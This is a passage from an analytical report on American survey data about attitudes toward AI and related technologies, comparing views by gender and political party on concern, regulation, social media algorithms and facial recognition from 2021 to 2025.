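The reason for women's sharper reaction is less certain. They may dislike uncertainty more than men do, or they may expect to lose out if the jobs disappear. Euronews (2026) reported that less risk-averse women were about as skeptical of AI as men, which supports the first explanation. But the researchers could not assign people an attitude to risk, and less risk-averse women may differ from other women in many other ways.

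The evidence on exposure is weaker. The Brighter Side of News noted that the study measured exposure mainly by education, assuming that people with more schooling can adapt more easily to AI. Later employment figures are consistent with the idea that women have more to lose. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) reported that men's employment grew faster than women's in the occupations most exposed to AI, and that workers without a bachelor's degree accounted for much of the difference. Those figures can't show what respondents expected when they took the survey in November 2023.

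Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* says the sample came from an opt-in YouGov panel. The average scores may therefore not match those of the two countries' populations. That matters less for the experiment, which compares answers within the sample. A bigger limitation is that the researchers tested only jobs. Aversion to uncertainty would fit the Center's suggestion about the safety of driverless cars, and it might extend to brain chips.

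A general fear of risk also does not fully explain who uses AI. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) compared the shares of men and women with the same worry who used generative AI frequently. Among people worried about disinformation, about 10% of each sex did. But among those worried about AI's effect on mental health, 24% of men and 12% of women did. That group had only 490 people, so the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, but it is still too large to put down to chance. The gap was 6 points among the 1,205 people worried about data privacy. Men and women who share these last two worries evidently act on them differently, perhaps because the women worry more intensely or because the men get more out of the tools.

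## Party affiliation, trust and regulation

In 2021, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about AI, and the party gap was wider than the gender gap. Rainie and colleagues found that 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats, including independents who lean toward each party, were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 40% of women and 34% of men. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be more excited than concerned (21% to 14%) or to feel both equally (48% to 40%).

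Age can't account for the whole 14-point party gap. Among adults 65 and older, 43% were more concerned than excited, compared with 31% of those under 30. Age alone would produce a gap of only 12 points even if every Republican were 65 or older and every Democrat were under 30.

Knowledge of AI cannot explain the party gap in concern either. Kennedy and colleagues found no meaningful party difference on the AI awareness scale in December 2022, when 34% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans got all six questions right. If Democrats and Republicans with the same score were equally concerned, the difference in scores would produce a gap in concern of only about 1 point.

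Kennedy and colleagues broke down the December 2022 responses to the excited-or-concerned question by awareness but not by party. The 2016 survey covered biomedical enhancement and did not include this question, so it can't provide an earlier comparison. The 2016 report mainly compared people by religion and gender, and its statistical controls did not include party.

### Too much regulation or too little

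The parties differed much more over regulation. For each of the six technologies in the 2021 survey, respondents said whether, if its use became widespread, they would worry more that government would go too far in regulating it or not far enough.

| Government will go too far, November 2021 | Republicans | Democrats | Gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic exoskeletons | 67% | 33% | 34 | 49% |
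| Driverless cars | 59% | 29% | 30 | 43% |
| Brain chips | 62% | 34% | 28 | 47% |
| Gene editing for babies | 62% | 35% | 27 | 47% |
| Facial recognition by police | 59% | 36% | 23 | 47% |
| Social media algorithms | 56% | 34% | 22 | 44% |

For every technology, most Republicans feared too much regulation and most Democrats feared too little. In their chapter on gene editing, Rainie and colleagues called the split "consistent with their broader views on government regulation."

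The answers fit this explanation, because they had little to do with how people felt about each technology. Far more adults called brain chips a bad idea (56%) than exoskeletons (24%), yet almost the same share feared too much regulation of each. Rainie and colleagues did not compare these answers with the same people's general views on regulation, which would have tested the explanation. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was also president at the time, so some Republicans may have been thinking of his administration and might have worried less about regulation by a Republican one.

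The question also has no option for people who expect the government to get regulation about right, or who don't care much either way. Only 2% or 3% of respondents skipped it. Someone slightly more worried about overreach counts the same as someone who opposes all regulation.

The answers therefore don't measure support for any particular rule. Although 59% of Republicans feared too much regulation of driverless cars, only 20% wanted federal agencies to have no role in setting standards for them. Most of the Republicans who feared too much regulation must have accepted at least a minor federal role.

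Many Republicans who feared too much regulation of driverless cars also wanted strict testing. Republicans were about 42% of adults, and those with this fear were about 25% of all adults. But 87% of adults wanted driverless cars tested to a higher standard than regular cars, leaving 13% who did not say so. Even if everyone in that 13% were a Republican with this fear, nearly half of the group would still have wanted the higher standard.

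A separate question asked how large a role various groups should play in setting standards. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to want a major role for federal agencies:

| Federal agencies should play a major role, November 2021 | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 38% | 66% | 28 |
| Facial recognition by police | 35% | 61% | 26 |
| Social media algorithms | 27% | 51% | 24 |
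| Robotic exoskeletons | 23% | 46% | 23 |

Supporters of the two parties disagreed about how much the government should do, but they ranked the four technologies in the same order. In both parties, support for a major federal role was highest for driverless cars and lowest for exoskeletons.

### Social media algorithms

Republicans and Democrats disagreed about both the value and the regulation of the algorithms that social media companies use to find false information. By 2021, companies had added fact-check labels to false posts about the 2020 presidential election and the coronavirus, so many people had already seen the results.

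| Social media algorithms, November 2021 | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad idea for society | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| Good idea for society | 22% | 53% | 31 |
| Political viewpoints are being censored | 86% | 58% | 28 |
| News and information are being wrongly removed | 83% | 57% | 26 |
| Trustworthy information is getting easier to find | 26% | 52% | 26 |
| People can have more meaningful conversations | 24% | 43% | 19 |
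| Little or no confidence that companies will use them appropriately | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Quick decisions matter more than accurate ones | 18% | 38% | 20 |

In each party, 29% were unsure whether the algorithms were a good or bad idea, so the gap between the parties does not come from one being less sure than the other. Opinions also differed more by party than by education. Half of postgraduates called the algorithms a good idea, compared with 32% of people with a high school education or less.

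Most Democrats, like most Republicans, had little or no confidence in the companies and thought they were censoring political views. Since 58% of Democrats thought censorship was happening and 53% called the algorithms a good idea, at least 11% held both views. These people may have accepted some censorship in order to remove false information, or they may not have minded which views the companies removed.

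In the question about speed, respondents chose between quick decisions that mistakenly remove some accurate information and accurate decisions that leave some false information up for longer. Majorities in both parties chose accuracy (79% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats). Republicans may favor accuracy more because they expect their own side's posts to be removed by mistake, but the survey did not ask for reasons.

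This dispute seems to be more about the companies than about AI. In June 2020, Republicans also stood out for lacking confidence in social media companies to decide which posts to label as inaccurate, whether or not the companies used an algorithm. That year, they were more likely than Democrats to say technology companies had too much power in the economy. Researchers could test whether AI contributes to the party gap by asking some respondents about algorithms and others about human fact-checkers at the same companies. If the gap were the same for both, AI would not be the cause.

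Despite distrust of the companies, just over half of Republicans (56%) worried more about too much government regulation of the algorithms than too little. That was the lowest Republican figure for any of the six technologies, but only 3 points below those for driverless cars and facial recognition. Republicans were also less likely than Democrats (42% vs. 58%) to want the companies to play a major role in setting standards.

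Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say it was important for companies to include people of different races and genders when creating the algorithms. The parties differed little on including people with different political viewpoints, which 65% of all adults called extremely or very important. Many Republicans saw political censorship, so one might have expected them to care more about this than Democrats did.

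### Whether party divides people over the technologies themselves

Views of facial recognition by police barely differed by party. Among Republicans, 48% thought it was a good idea and 25% a bad idea, compared with 43% and 30% of Democrats. These 5-point gaps are only slightly larger than sampling error.

The parties disagreed more about who should set the rules for it. More Republicans than Democrats wanted police departments to play a major role (56% to 45%), while Democrats were far more likely to want federal agencies to play one. Republicans therefore preferred official oversight to come from the police, rather than opposing it in general.

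Opinions on exoskeletons followed a similar pattern. Rainie and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats clearly differed over how large a role federal agencies should have in setting standards, but differed modestly or not at all over the roles of workers, employers and developers.

The 2022 report has no comparable party figures on whether brain chips, gene editing, exoskeletons or driverless cars are good for society. Its charts for these technologies show opinion by gender, education and familiarity instead. The party gaps may have been too small to report, but the missing figures don't prove that. Any party gap on brain chips or gene editing would also be hard to interpret without controlling for religious commitment, which is higher among Republicans and strongly divides opinion on both technologies.

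The published figures suggest that Republicans and Democrats differ mainly over who should control a technology. They were at least 22 points apart on regulation for all six technologies. Of the two technologies with party figures on their value to society, only the algorithms had a large gap, and their main users were companies that Republicans especially distrusted.

But control is probably not the whole explanation. The excited-or-concerned question does not mention government or companies, yet Republicans were 14 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned. When people who were more concerned than excited explained why in their own words, 19% mentioned job losses and 16% mentioned surveillance, hacking or privacy. Only 3% mentioned how the government or technology companies would use AI, and 2% a lack of regulation. Rainie and colleagues did not publish these reasons by party, so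 Republicans' reasons may have differed.

### Party opinion after 2021

Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that the party gap in concern about AI had disappeared by 2025. The 2023 figure for Republicans in this table is based on the 9-point fall between 2023 and 2025 that Anderson and Bishop reported.

| More concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats | Republicans minus Democrats |
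|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 13 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | −1 |

Concern first rose by about 15 points in both parties, leaving the gap between them almost unchanged. Tech Brew (2025) linked this rise to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The timing fits, since concern among all adults was still only 38% that December, just after the release. The gap then closed as Republican concern fell by 9 points and Democratic concern rose by another 5.

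Between 2021 and 2025, the share who were more excited than concerned fell by 11 points among Democrats but by only 3 among Republicans. Mahoning Matters reported that the 2025 share was 10% among Democrats and 11% among Republicans, and that 39% of each party were equally excited and concerned.

Anderson and Bishop did not test why the parties converged. One possible reason is that people worry less about AI when their own party is in power. This would fit the fall in Republican concern and the latest rise among Democrats, since Donald Trump, a Republican, replaced Biden in January 2025. But most of the Democratic increase came between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, so it must have had another cause.

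The June 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents, about as many as each half of the 2021 sample, so a 1-point gap is well within sampling error. Other pollsters found similar agreement between the parties. Tech Brew listed surveys by the AI Policy Institute, YouGov (for the University of Massachusetts Amherst) and a public consultation program at the University of Maryland.

In spring 2026, *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) still used the June 2025 survey for the Center's figure on overall concern, so these figures do not show whether the agreement lasted into 2026.

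The parties continued to disagree about regulation. In March 2025 the Center asked 3,605 adults how much they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop reported that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States a lot or some. More Democrats than Republicans trusted the European Union (54% compared with about a third). Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

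Trusting a government to regulate effectively is different from wanting it to regulate more, so this doesn't necessarily mark a reversal from 2021, when Democrats wanted a larger federal role. Republicans could have trusted the Trump administration, and Democrats distrusted it, because it seemed unlikely to go too far in regulating AI. Democrats' greater trust in the European Union, which had already passed a broad AI law, also suggests that they had not turned against regulation itself.

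Respondents to a survey covered by ScienceBlog were asked more directly whether the government had done enough about AI, and 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said it had done too little. The 24-point gap is similar in size and direction to those of 2021, but this time a majority of Republicans also wanted more action. The two results are compatible, because someone can think the government has done too little so far and still worry that it will go too far.
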